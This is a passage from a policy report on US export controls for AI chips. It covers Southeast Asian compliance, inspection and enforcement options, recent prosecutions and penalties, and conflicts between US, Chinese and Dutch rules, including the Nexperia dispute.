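Singapore objected mildly and offered help. A government spokesperson called the country "a trusted international business hub" that doesn't condone companies using it to break other countries' laws (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Wong said his government tracks how chips are used in Singapore's data centres and can facilitate checks by US authorities. He expected Singapore to manage the loss of transshipment trade and worried more about access to chips that local companies need. On 17 November Teo met BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements to keep "trusted access" for Singapore's users.

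Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre operators to comply with the American rule, though he said he was unsure how it would affect their financing. The next day his deputy told Parliament that Malaysia would work with customs and other enforcement agencies to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). Malaysia had signed a trade agreement with the United States in 2025, and Article 5.2 concerns alignment with American export controls. By signing it, Malaysia went further than Singapore towards accepting rules that the United States wrote alone.

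English-language coverage has carried much less from Bangkok, Jakarta and Brasília, where the governments have smaller chip markets to protect.

Companies complained mostly about delays. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, expects new projects to be delayed by months and says lenders will wait if a borrower can't tell them when its chips will arrive. He thinks the burden falls on regional cloud companies, traders, and any telecoms company or research institute that wants to own its chips. Suppliers including Nvidia have reportedly paused or reduced shipments to Singapore, though the Singapore government says those reports are unconfirmed.

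### Who should do the inspecting

American officers have the licence file and the serial numbers, and they don't depend on the host country's data-centre industry, but there are few of them. The new requirement makes this shortage worse, because four of the five countries are in Southeast Asia and any doubtful application could call for a pre-licence check. Posting ten more officers to the region would cost little compared with the value of one large server order, though they would still need an invitation to each building.

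Host-state inspectors can arrive without the owner's consent and compare what they find with import declarations, company registers and electricity bills. But they have weak incentives to find violations. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and an inspector who finds that servers are missing may embarrass a ministry that recruited the operator. Inspectors may also lack legal grounds to act, because renting chips to a Chinese company doesn't break Singaporean or Malaysian export law.

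Joint teams make up for much of this. BIS would bring the list of serial numbers and choose the sample, and the host's officers would open the doors and use their powers to demand records. Each side would also make it harder for the other to ignore a bad result. Singapore and the United States did this at Megaspeed in June 2025, so it can work. The failure in that case came earlier, when two governments investigated the same company for about four months without sharing information. A standing agreement should therefore require each side to tell the other when it opens an inquiry into a company's chips, unless a prosecutor certifies that this would endanger a case.

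Remote verification, including the location checks in the Chip Security Act, is best used to decide which sites the joint team visits. The team should first visit sites where a chip has stopped responding or where power use doesn't match chip imports. A remote check that finds no problem shouldn't replace a visit, because the owner controls the machine and its connection.

### Whether a licence requirement rewards cooperation

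A host government that helps American inspectors takes some risk, because China is the largest trading partner of Singapore and Malaysia, and Chinese companies rent much of the region's computing power. The host may also have to explain at home why foreign officials are counting servers on its territory. In return, it hopes for faster access to new chips, more investment, and a reputation that reassures banks and suppliers.

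Malaysia's record suggests that the threat of a licence requirement produces cooperation. Bloomberg reported on 4 July 2025 that Washington had drafted a rule to restrict AI chips going to Malaysia and Thailand, and Malaysia announced its permit rule ten days later. The timing doesn't prove that the draft led to the permit rule, but the sequence resembles the Dutch case, in which the government took over control of ASML's older machines after BIS had claimed authority over them.

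Washington held back its draft but imposed the requirement on Malaysia 16 months later. Thailand, which had announced nothing comparable, got the same treatment. A Malaysian minister could reasonably conclude that cooperation had delayed the requirement, or that one scandal in Singapore had mattered more than anything Malaysia did.

The rule's heavier threat is that Commerce will monitor for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions and Entity List designations, according to The Vanguard USA. Import restrictions would hurt Malaysia badly because it sells the United States a lot of electronics. The threat may discourage a government from investigating smuggling thoroughly, since each case its inspectors find is also evidence that smuggling happens there.

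BIS could correct this by judging governments on how they respond to diversion rather than how many cases come to light. A country that finds 200 missing servers, reports them and prosecutes the sellers should get better terms than one that reports nothing.

The rule has a procedure for adding countries, and BIS should publish an equally clear test for relaxing the requirement. For instance, a country could earn a presumption of approval for its companies if it allows joint checks within 30 days of a request, shares import records by serial number, and makes it an offence to lie about who will use a controlled chip. Local operators that pass two checks could then get the same exemption as American companies and file the same monthly reports. Singapore could probably meet such a test within a year, and Malaysia's disclosure duty would take it part of the way. Indonesia would first have to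 pass a law, and the test would give Washington something specific to offer in exchange.

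## Investigating and punishing violations

When an inspector finds servers missing, someone has to prove who moved them and decide on a punishment. In the United States, the Commerce Department can fine a company and stop it from exporting, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges, which can lead to prison.

### Who investigates and who charges

BIS's Office of Export Enforcement has its own federal agents, who can subpoena records, stop shipments, make arrests and look up the exporter's licence files. Homeland Security Investigations, part of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, contributes customs data and border searches. The FBI usually joins through its counterintelligence division. The Pentagon's criminal investigators sometimes take part, as in the October 2026 case against Greg Lui, a California server dealer, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested,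 faces up to 20 years in prison*.

Federal prosecutors decide whether to file criminal charges. They work in the local US attorney's office and in the Justice Department's Counterintelligence and Export Control Section.

BIS runs administrative cases itself. Its lawyers send the company a charging letter, and an administrative law judge hears the case if the company contests it. The Under Secretary then makes the final decision. Most companies settle before that.

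| | Administrative case | Criminal case |
|---|---|---|
| Who brings it | BIS | Justice Department |
| What it must prove | That the violation probably happened, whatever the company intended | Beyond reasonable doubt, that the defendant acted wilfully |
| Maximum penalty under ECRA | About $375,000 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater, for each violation | $1 million for each violation and, for a person, 20 years in prison |
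| Other consequences | Loss of licences, or a ban on exporting | Forfeiture, and up to 10 years in prison for smuggling |

The criminal fine can exceed $1 million, because general federal law also allows a fine of twice the gain from an offence. BIS and the Justice Department normally have five years from a violation to act, though companies under investigation often agree to extend the deadline.

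### Cadence and Applied Materials

Cadence, a California maker of chip-design tools, faced both kinds of case. It sold $45.3 million of tools to a Chinese military university on the Entity List, according to Bacic (2025), in *American Leader in Semiconductor Design Agrees To Pay $140M*. The sales went through an associated organisation and included at least 59 exports up to September 2020, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025).

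In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy. In *DOJ and BIS Flex Enforcement Priorities*, Duffy, Lenzner and colleagues trace the intentional misconduct to a few employees of its Chinese subsidiary. Cadence faced nearly $118 million in criminal penalties and more than $95 million in civil penalties, according to Mondaq's *Technology Company Pleads Guilty to Export Control Violations*. Each agency gave partial credit for payments to the other, so Cadence paid about $140.6 million in all, or 3.1 times the value of the sales.

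Applied Materials settled an administrative case in February 2026. It had shipped $126 million of ion implanters, machines that change silicon's electrical properties, to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then to a Chinese company on the Entity List. The penalty was $252 million, twice the value of the goods and the most the statute allows, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). The company must also audit its export compliance, and the executives responsible for the shipments have left.

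Applied Materials (2026) attributed the shipments to a misunderstanding of the rules. If so, wilfulness would have been hard to prove, but BIS could impose the maximum fine without proving it. This is the main reason to keep administrative penalties, whichever department runs them. But the $252 million fine is only about three days of the company's sales.

### The smuggling cases

In their November joint statement on Megaspeed, the Department of Justice (2026) and Commerce said that the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". The public record supports the figure of 17 if one company is counted as a defendant.

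| Case | Defendants | Alleged scale | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, August 2025 | 2 people | Tens of millions of dollars | One sentence, probably from this case |
| Houston, Operation Gatekeeper | 3 people and a company | At least $160 million | One person and the company pleaded guilty |
| Tampa, November 2025 | 4 people | 400 A100 chips shipped, others intercepted | Charged |
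| New York, March 2026 | 3 people | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million diverted | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive |
| Thailand route | 3 people | Millions of dollars | Charged |
| Los Angeles, October 2026 | 1 person | More than $300 million | Arrested |

That makes 16 people and Hao Global, a Houston company. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five cases, consistent with this total. It also reports that one ruling excluded key evidence, so some of these prosecutions may fail.

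The claim of "billions" depends on the New York case. The $510 million in that case covers only a few weeks in April and May 2025, and adding the Houston and October 2026 cases brings the total to about $970 million. The total exceeds $1 billion only if much more of the $2.5 billion also went to China.

**Operation Gatekeeper.** Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. They and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. More than $50 million of the funding came from China. The government seized over $50 million in chips and cash, and Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison.

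The other two defendants, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, pleaded not guilty and face a jury trial in Houston, according to The Wire China. On the day the Justice Department announced the operation, President Trump signalled that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). The change doesn't excuse earlier unlicensed shipments, but it makes persuading jurors or smugglers that the chips are dangerous harder.

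Prosecutors in New York charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of a US server maker; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker. The Department of Justice alleges in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* that a company in Southeast Asia bought the maker's servers as a front for Chinese customers. News reports identify the maker as Supermicro, which is not a defendant.

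Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including obstruction of justice, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. His sentencing is set for September 2027. Liaw pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027.

Prosecutors say Lui told manufacturers that his servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore, where exports needed no licence at the time. The indictment describes an order of about $7.6 million for 27 servers with H100 chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026).

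Prosecutors describe similar methods in these schemes: false statements about the customer, intermediaries that looked legitimate, and shipments through countries with looser rules. The paperwork could look complete at every step, so investigators needed bank records, messages and cooperating witnesses to connect the first buyer to the last one.

In June 2026 a California court sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips, according to *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026). This was the only reported sentence, and it was well below the statutory maximum.

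In the joint statement, the departments also claimed an "eighteen-fold increase" in Commerce's export penalties compared with the Biden administration, but gave no supporting figures. The increase can't plausibly be in total fines, because BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in April 2023 for sales to Huawei, and eighteen times that alone would be $5.4 billion. The fines on Cadence and Applied Materials add up to about $347 million before credits. The departments may have compared average fines or a narrower group of cases.

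### Money, staff and the number of smuggled chips

Judging by the increase it has requested for fiscal 2027, BIS has a current budget of about $235 million for all its work, which is less than the value of the servers in the Lui case. In 2024 officials said BIS had roughly 150 agents to cover every controlled product.

The best caseload figure comes from an anonymous person familiar with the department, who counted "50 or 60 investigations" involving Nvidia chips and outside companies in CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*. If all 150 agents had worked only on 55 such cases, each case would have had fewer than three agents.

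Researchers and journalists have estimated how many chips smugglers get through:

- In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security put the number smuggled to China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. Its researchers worked from reported cases and other market evidence and allowed for smuggling that nobody had reported.
- In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the previous three months. Its reporters used sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who knew about the deals. The figure is a minimum, because it covers only sales they could trace.

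Lui's order makes it possible to compare the two. If each of his 27 servers held eight chips, he paid about $35,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. At that price, the chips in the think tank's median estimate would be worth about $4.9 billion, and those in its low estimate $350 million.

The $970 million in the three largest smuggling cases would buy about 28,000 chips. That is a fifth of the median estimate of chips smuggled in 2024, although the cases run from 2023 to 2025. The share that investigators catch could be much higher or lower, because the low estimate is under 28,000 chips and the high one is many times more. BIS and Congress therefore don't know whether a bigger enforcement budget would catch most smuggling or only a little more of it.

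### When a fine outweighs the profit

After Lui's arrest, Nvidia called smuggling "a losing proposition", according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. Whether that is true depends on the profit from smuggling, the fine and the chance of punishment.

Suppose an illegal deal is worth $100 million and earns a profit of 20%, or $20 million. The maximum administrative fine is $200 million. If *p* is the chance of paying it, the expected fine is *p* × $200 million, and it exceeds the profit when

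*p* > 20 ÷ 200 = 10%.

A smaller fine has to be more likely to have the same effect.

| Fine as a share of the deal's value | Example | Chance of punishment needed at 20% profit |
|---|---|---|
| 310% | Cadence, both agencies together | 6.4% |
| 200% | Applied Materials | 10% |
| 100% | A fine equal to the sale | 20% |
| 27% | Seagate | 73% |

Seagate's actual break-even chance of being caught was lower, at just under 50%, because BIS estimated that its fine was more than twice the profit on the sales. That is still far above the chance a company would probably expect.

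The example leaves out several things that weaken punishment. Fines arrive late. If the company pays five years after the deal and could have earned 10% a year on the money, the $200 million costs it only about $124 million in terms of money at the time of the deal, and the break-even chance rises to 16%. A front company with no assets may never pay. A buyer in China can offer a smuggler more than a 20% margin. Inside a large company, the salesperson who arranged the deal may keep a bonus while the shareholders pay the fine.

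It also leaves out three factors that make punishment stronger. Many people fear prison more than losing money, and a fine on the front company can't replace it. A company that loses its export privileges also loses its legal sales, which would cost Applied Materials far more than $252 million. Investigators who find one illegal shipment usually find the earlier ones, so one discovery can lead to punishment for a whole series of deals.

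Fines are based on the value of the goods, and the most important thing they leave out is the harm the export causes. Paying a fine also doesn't bring the chips back. Stopping a shipment of AI chips is therefore worth more than punishing the exporter later, which is a reason to fund agents who can detain goods at a warehouse instead of relying only on larger penalties.

### Enforcement in allied countries

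Allied authorities can arrest people and seize records that American agents can't reach. Their maximum sentences are mostly lower than the American one.

| | Main investigators | Longest prison term for illegal exports | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Customs and the fiscal investigation service | 6 years | In 2025 a court gave a former ASML engineer 3 years for passing chip know-how to Russia |
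| Japan | Police, while METI can ban a company from exporting | 10 years for goods linked to weapons of mass destruction | Police arrested three people from a machinery maker in 2020, and the case collapsed |
| Germany | Customs investigators | 5 years, or 15 for commercial or organised cases | In 2024 a court gave a trader 6 years and 9 months for supplying electronics for Russian drones |
| Taiwan | Prosecutors and the Investigation Bureau | 5 years | In August 2026 prosecutors indicted nine people over Nvidia servers |

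Of these cases, only Taiwan's is about AI chips. Prosecutors in Keelung allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China, EconoTimes reports. That would be 592 chips if each server held eight.

Taiwan can also reach people whom the United States can't. Chang, who remains at large, lives there. Taiwan has no extradition treaty with Washington and doesn't normally hand over its own citizens, but its prosecutors could charge him if his conduct also broke Taiwanese law. Taiwan and the United States have had an agreement on sharing evidence since 2002.

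The Dutch and German cases both concerned Russia, where EU sanctions make nearly any sensitive export illegal. A case about China is harder to bring because investigators must first show that the machine needed a licence. Dutch investigators can't act against ASML engineers who service machines in advanced Chinese plants, because Dutch law allows that work.

Investigators who don't understand the control list, or who ignore the officials who do, can seriously harm people who broke no rule. In March 2020, Tokyo police arrested three men from Ohkawara Kakohki for exporting spray dryers, which turn liquids into powder, without a licence. The police had relied on a broad reading of the control list that officials at METI, Japan's trade ministry, had at first doubted. One of the men, a 72-year-old adviser, died of cancer after courts had repeatedly refused him bail. Prosecutors dropped the case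 in 2021, and in May 2025 the Tokyo High Court ruled the investigation unlawful and ordered compensation.

### Whether to move enforcement out of Commerce

The Japanese case supports keeping investigators close to the people who write and interpret the rules. BIS agents can ask the agency's own engineers whether a chip needs a licence. BIS can also combine a fine with other measures, such as refusing the company's next licence.

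The same Under Secretary supervises the agents, approves licences and makes the final decision in contested penalty cases, and he reports to a Secretary whose job includes promoting exports. Four people with knowledge of the department told CBS News in December 2026 that investigations of Nvidia chip exports had nearly stopped in 2025. They blamed Secretary Lutnick and Under Secretary Kessler. One said repeated meetings with Nvidia executives had preceded the cuts to the caseload. Some agents took their cases to the FBI instead, and the Supermicro case reportedly began in BIS.

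Lutnick's spokesman called the allegations of interference "completely false". All four sources were anonymous, and former officials may have grievances. Closing weak cases is also a normal part of enforcement. But the account is specific enough to check, because the files should show who closed each case and why.

BIS can also weaken enforcement by declining to enforce its own rules. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that Kessler had not confirmed whether BIS was enforcing the worldwide licence requirement on which its checks on foundries relied, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). BIS had said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which contained that requirement. Moving the agents to another department wouldn't have helped, since it is hard to punish a company for ignoring a rule that the government has said it won't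 enforce.

**Justice** already runs the criminal cases and does not have to promote exports. Prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, not a target, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas*. But Justice's usual tools require proof of intent, so a department built around prosecution might neglect careless companies. It also faces political pressure. While those investigations were open, Attorney General Todd Blanche said he had no reason to call Nvidia "anything but a good corporate citizen". Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, has criticised the department for not pressing Nvidia harder.

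**Homeland Security Investigations** has thousands of agents and offices in dozens of countries, so it could add people faster than BIS. It is strongest when goods cross the American border. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia to China never crosses it, and most Nvidia chips start in Taiwan. In 2025 the administration moved many of these agents to immigration work, and chip cases could easily lose out to other priorities again.

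**Treasury's sanctions office** can fine companies without proving intent, and since 2024 it has had ten years to act on sanctions violations instead of five. It can trace who owns a shell company, freeze a smuggler's assets and cut the smuggler off from banks that deal in dollars. Those penalties would affect foreign brokers who ignore a BIS fine. But the office has no criminal agents of its own, and Treasury's limited knowledge of chips and its role in trade talks with China would be as much of a problem in enforcement as in rule-writing.

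The case for moving all of BIS's enforcement is therefore weak. Any of the three departments would still need BIS to say which goods required a licence, and agents would lose time during the move. If the CBS account is right, the agents' informal route to the FBI kept some cases going, and Congress could make that route formal. BIS agents should be able to take evidence of a crime to federal prosecutors without approval from the Under Secretary or the Secretary.

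Congress should also require political appointees to give a written reason whenever they close or delay a case, with a copy to Commerce's inspector general. It should require a log of contacts between senior officials and companies connected to open cases. Someone other than the Under Secretary should make the final decision in contested penalty cases. Extending BIS's time limit for bringing cases to ten years, as Congress has done for sanctions, would help with schemes that take years to uncover. Justice should keep the criminal cases, and Treasury should freeze the assets of foreign smugglers who cannot be brought to court.

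## When governments' rules conflict

A company can obey every American export rule and still break another country's law, because several governments claim authority over the same goods and owners.

Sometimes two governments both require a licence for the same sale, as the United States and Taiwan do for some chipmaking machines. The company can obey both, but it has to satisfy the stricter government and wait for the slower one.

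The conflict is worse when one government forbids what another demands. American law can stop a German supplier from selling to a blacklisted Chinese company, while Chinese law may let that company sue the supplier for refusing. The supplier then has to break one law or leave one of the markets.

Governments also change their rules at different times. BIS began licensing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, but Beijing had not relaxed its own rules and kept hundreds of thousands of the chips waiting in Hong Kong.

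### The autumn of 2025

BIS issued its Affiliates Rule on 29 September 2025. Until then, the Entity List's restrictions did not apply to a listed company's subsidiary if it was legally separate and not itself listed. The new rule covered any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed companies.

In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), two listed companies own 35% and 15% of Company C. BIS adds these stakes to get 50%, so the rule covers C. Company C owns half of Company D, so the rule also covers D, even though the listed companies' combined share of D is only 25% (50% × 50%).

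BIS wrote the rule to stop listed companies from evading controls by creating new subsidiaries. It copied the 50% threshold from Treasury's sanctions rules so that exporters could reuse research they already did, but it made exporters liable even for honest mistakes about ownership. A seller that knew a listed company owned part of a buyer, but not how much, had to find out, use a licence exception or apply for a licence. The rule took effect the day BIS filed it, and the public had 30 days to comment afterwards.

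The rule immediately affected Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars and electronics. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024.

On 30 September the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 emergency law to take control of Nexperia's major decisions. The government cited "serious governance shortcomings" and accused Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder and then Nexperia's chief executive, of a conflict of interest, according to Cybernews' *Nexperia takes Wingtech and founder to court over alleged $2B damages*. The government feared that Europe would lose important technology. In early October an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and took away most of Wingtech's voting rights.

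Court papers later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace Zhang to get an exemption from an ownership rule. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure. It had its own reasons to act, but the American warning was an additional one.

China responded on 4 October by barring Nexperia's Chinese unit from exporting. Nexperia sent most of its European-made chips to Dongguan, in southern China, for packaging, so carmakers soon ran short of chips.

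On 9 October China's commerce ministry issued much broader controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and some chipmaking materials. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) describes Chinese versions of three American rules: de minimis, foreign direct product and 50% ownership.

The Chinese threshold was far lower than the American one. Under the ministry's Notice 61, a listed foreign-made item needed a Chinese permit if certain Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value, according to a translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025). If a Japanese company sold a $20,000 motor to an American toolmaker, $20 worth of those rare earths in its magnets could be enough to require a permit. The usual American threshold of 25% would be $5,000 for the same motor.

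China would in principle refuse permits for foreign military users, companies on its lists, and subsidiaries in which those companies held 50% or more. The requirement for foreign-made goods was due to start on 1 December 2025, and new controls on battery materials on 8 November, according to Mayer Brown (2025).

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed on a truce. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November, after 42 days in force. China suspended its October controls for a year, before most had taken effect, and allowed Nexperia to resume civilian exports. The Dutch minister, who was not a party to the truce, suspended his order on 19 November, but the Amsterdam court's measures stayed in place.

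### When the suspension was due to end

Under BIS's 2025 suspension, the Affiliates Rule would return automatically on 10 November 2026. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to extend their truce to 10 January 2027, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026). But BIS hadn't changed the regulation by 28 October, when Dechert's *BIS Affiliates Rule* (2026) advised companies to prepare for the rule's return. BIS filed the extension on Thursday 5 November, four days before the old suspension ran out.

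China announced matching extensions that Monday. On 24 November it also extended the pause in its separate ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

| Measure | Began | Suspended until |
|---|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's controls of 9 October on rare earths, batteries and industrial diamonds | October 2025 | 10 January 2027 |
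| China's ban on dual-use exports to 16 US organisations | April 2025 | About 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on trade and new investment by 11 US organisations | April 2025 | About 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | December 2024 | 27 January 2027 |
| Dutch government's order on Nexperia | September 2025 | No end date announced |
| Dutch court's measures on Nexperia | October 2025 | Still in force |

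China also kept its April 2025 licence requirement for seven rare earths, so magnet exporters still need Chinese permission for many shipments.

Companies can't be sure what the American suspension covers. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises that sellers must still investigate unclear ownership because of a warning sign that the rule added to the EAR. That seems wrong, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) paused all of the rule's changes, including those to the part of the EAR that contains the warning sign. The older duty to resolve suspicious circumstances continues, so a careful seller would probably ask about ownership anyway.

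In both suspensions, BIS also said that it had not considered the comments it had invited and would do so in some later rulemaking. Exporters who wrote in October 2025 about the cost of tracing owners may therefore face the same rule text in January 2027.

### How China puts pressure on companies

China's strongest tool is control over materials that are hard to buy elsewhere. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and 36% of its mined antimony, according to American government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Beijing banned mineral exports to the United States in December 2024 in retaliation for the Biden administration's expanded chip controls. In 2025 China's controls helped make Washington back down.

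China also restricts individual companies. Suppliers can't send dual-use goods to a company on its export control list. China can bar foreign companies on its Unreliable Entity List from all trade with China and from new investment there, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). On 9 October 2025 the commerce ministry added 14 companies to that list, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *China expands export control on rare earth minerals and more*. One was TechInsights, the research firm that had found a TSMC-made processor inside a Huawei chip. A company can therefore lose access to China for investigating smuggling.

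Chinese law can also punish companies for obeying foreign laws. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 bans organisations from carrying out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese companies, and lets those companies sue violators in Chinese courts. Under separate rules from the same year, the commerce ministry can order companies not to comply with foreign laws that improperly restrict Chinese companies' business with third countries.

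The remote-access rule of November 2026 seems to fit that description, because it limits what a Malaysian data centre may rent to a Chinese customer. An order from Beijing would matter little to an operator with no business in China, but a cloud company with assets in both countries could face a Chinese lawsuit for doing what BIS requires.

Beijing also tells Chinese customers not to buy certain foreign chips. In August 2025 officials urged companies to avoid Nvidia's H20, especially for government work. The following month the internet regulator told large technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to the Financial Times. Reuters reported in November 2025 that state-funded data centres had to use Chinese AI chips, and that some had to remove foreign ones already installed.

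Chinese officials often give this guidance privately, so Nvidia has no published decision to challenge. Beijing can use the guidance both to retaliate against Washington and to protect Huawei.

### Beijing's reasons

After BIS issued the remote-access rule, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He argued that Washington was stretching national security to hold back China's high-tech industries and interfering in China's trade with other countries. The commerce ministry said the rule departed from a consensus between the two presidents, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

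The complaint about other countries is partly fair, because the rule also burdens buyers there that have no Chinese users. Beijing's objection to long-arm jurisdiction is less credible, because Beijing claimed similar jurisdiction in Notice 61. It justified that notice on national security grounds, saying that Chinese rare earths had reached military users through foreign companies. BIS gives much the same reason for controlling chips.

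The claim about a consensus is hard to judge. The White House's published list of American commitments from Busan included suspending the Affiliates Rule but no promise to stop issuing chip controls. The presidents may have agreed on more in private.

A week after its threat, China extended its pause on minerals export controls instead of retaliating. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, suggests in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that China held back because Beijing sees Trump as its best protection against further controls, and reimposing its own would wreck the truce. But William Yang of the International Crisis Group told CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that he expects more tit-for-tat measures once the new Congress meets in January.

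### How Nexperia split in two

Nexperia couldn't satisfy both the Dutch and the Chinese authorities, and its Dutch and Chinese operations stopped working together. In October 2025 the Dutch head office stopped sending silicon wafers to the Dongguan plant. The Chinese unit told its staff to follow local managers and looked for wafers in China. The governments then eased their measures and the chip shortage subsided, but the company remained divided, according to The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*.

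The managers appointed by the Amsterdam court have proposed making Nexperia's split permanent. Wingtech would keep the Chinese operations, and outside investors would take a majority of the rest. Wingtech refused and called the plan an expropriation, according to ABC Color's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia* (2026).

Both sides then sued in their home countries. In Amsterdam, Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese units, alleging that they built a competing supply chain. In China, Wingtech is seeking 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion. On 2 November 2026 a Dongguan court barred six defendants, including Nexperia companies and managers, from selling shares in the business or certain patents and other assets. The fine for disobeying is 100,000 yuan, about $15,000, a day.

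Nine days later the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech answered that the Dutch order has no effect in China and warned that anyone who helps breach the Dongguan order could be liable there, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

The two orders don't yet contradict each other. Wingtech could obey the Dutch court by dropping the claims, because no Chinese court requires it to keep suing. The courts would directly contradict each other if the Amsterdam court told Nexperia's managers to carry out the split, because the Dongguan court forbids them to transfer the shares. The daily fine would cost them only about $5.5 million a year. They have more reason to worry about the 2.14 billion yuan (about $320 million) of assets that the Dongguan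 court froze in August.

Nexperia is an extreme case because few companies have a Chinese owner and a European head office. But other multinationals can also separate their Chinese business from the rest, so that each part answers mainly to one government. They then have to pay for duplicate factories and suppliers, and the split can defeat the purpose of the control. For example, the Dutch government intervened to keep technology in Europe, but Nexperia says in its lawsuit that an independent Chinese rival grew out of the dispute.

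### Warning other governments first

BIS could tell allied governments about a new rule before publishing it. For an ownership rule, confidential notice would be less risky than public notice, which would give a listed company time to sell shares in a subsidiary until its stake fell to 49%. The State Department could notify the governments, using a list from BIS of the allied companies that the rule would affect.

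The Nexperia case shows that warning alone isn't enough. The Dutch government knew about the danger for at least three months, and BIS should also have used that time to decide on exemptions. The End-User Review Committee can exclude a particular subsidiary from the Affiliates Rule, but BIS invited companies to apply only after the rule had taken effect.

Consulting Beijing before publishing a rule would invite it to bargain over the terms. A limited channel for questions could still help after publication, for example by clarifying whether a civilian order needs a permit. The US Commerce Department and China's commerce ministry set up an exchange of information on export control enforcement in August 2023, and career officials from both could run something similar.

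### Accepting each other's licences

Under mutual recognition, governments would accept each other's export licences. Within the EU, a licence from one member state is already valid throughout the bloc. The State Department would have to negotiate a wider system, which BIS and allied licensing offices would then have to run.

Before agreeing to mutual recognition of licences, BIS would need confidence that an ally reviews buyers as strictly as it does, and American law limits how much licensing information BIS can share. Mutual recognition could sensibly start with machines and buyers that both countries already control, so that a Taiwanese toolmaker, for example, would no longer have to apply to both governments. It can't work between Washington and Beijing, since each uses its licences partly to keep goods from companies that the other wants to supply.

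### Using the same ownership test

A common ownership threshold would reduce the research that companies must do. The American rule covers a 50:50 joint venture with a listed company, while British sanctions law requires ownership of more than 50%, or control by other means. Treasury and BIS could agree on a definition with their allied counterparts.

Rules can conflict even when governments use the same ownership threshold. In October 2025 the United States and China both used 50%, but their rules conflicted because they had listed different companies. A public register of covered subsidiaries would help sellers more than a shared threshold. BIS could maintain it with Treasury's help in tracing ownership, and companies could correct mistakes about themselves. The register would have to state that a subsidiary may be covered even if it isn't named, or listed companies would create new subsidiaries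 to avoid the rules.

### Keeping controls out of trade talks

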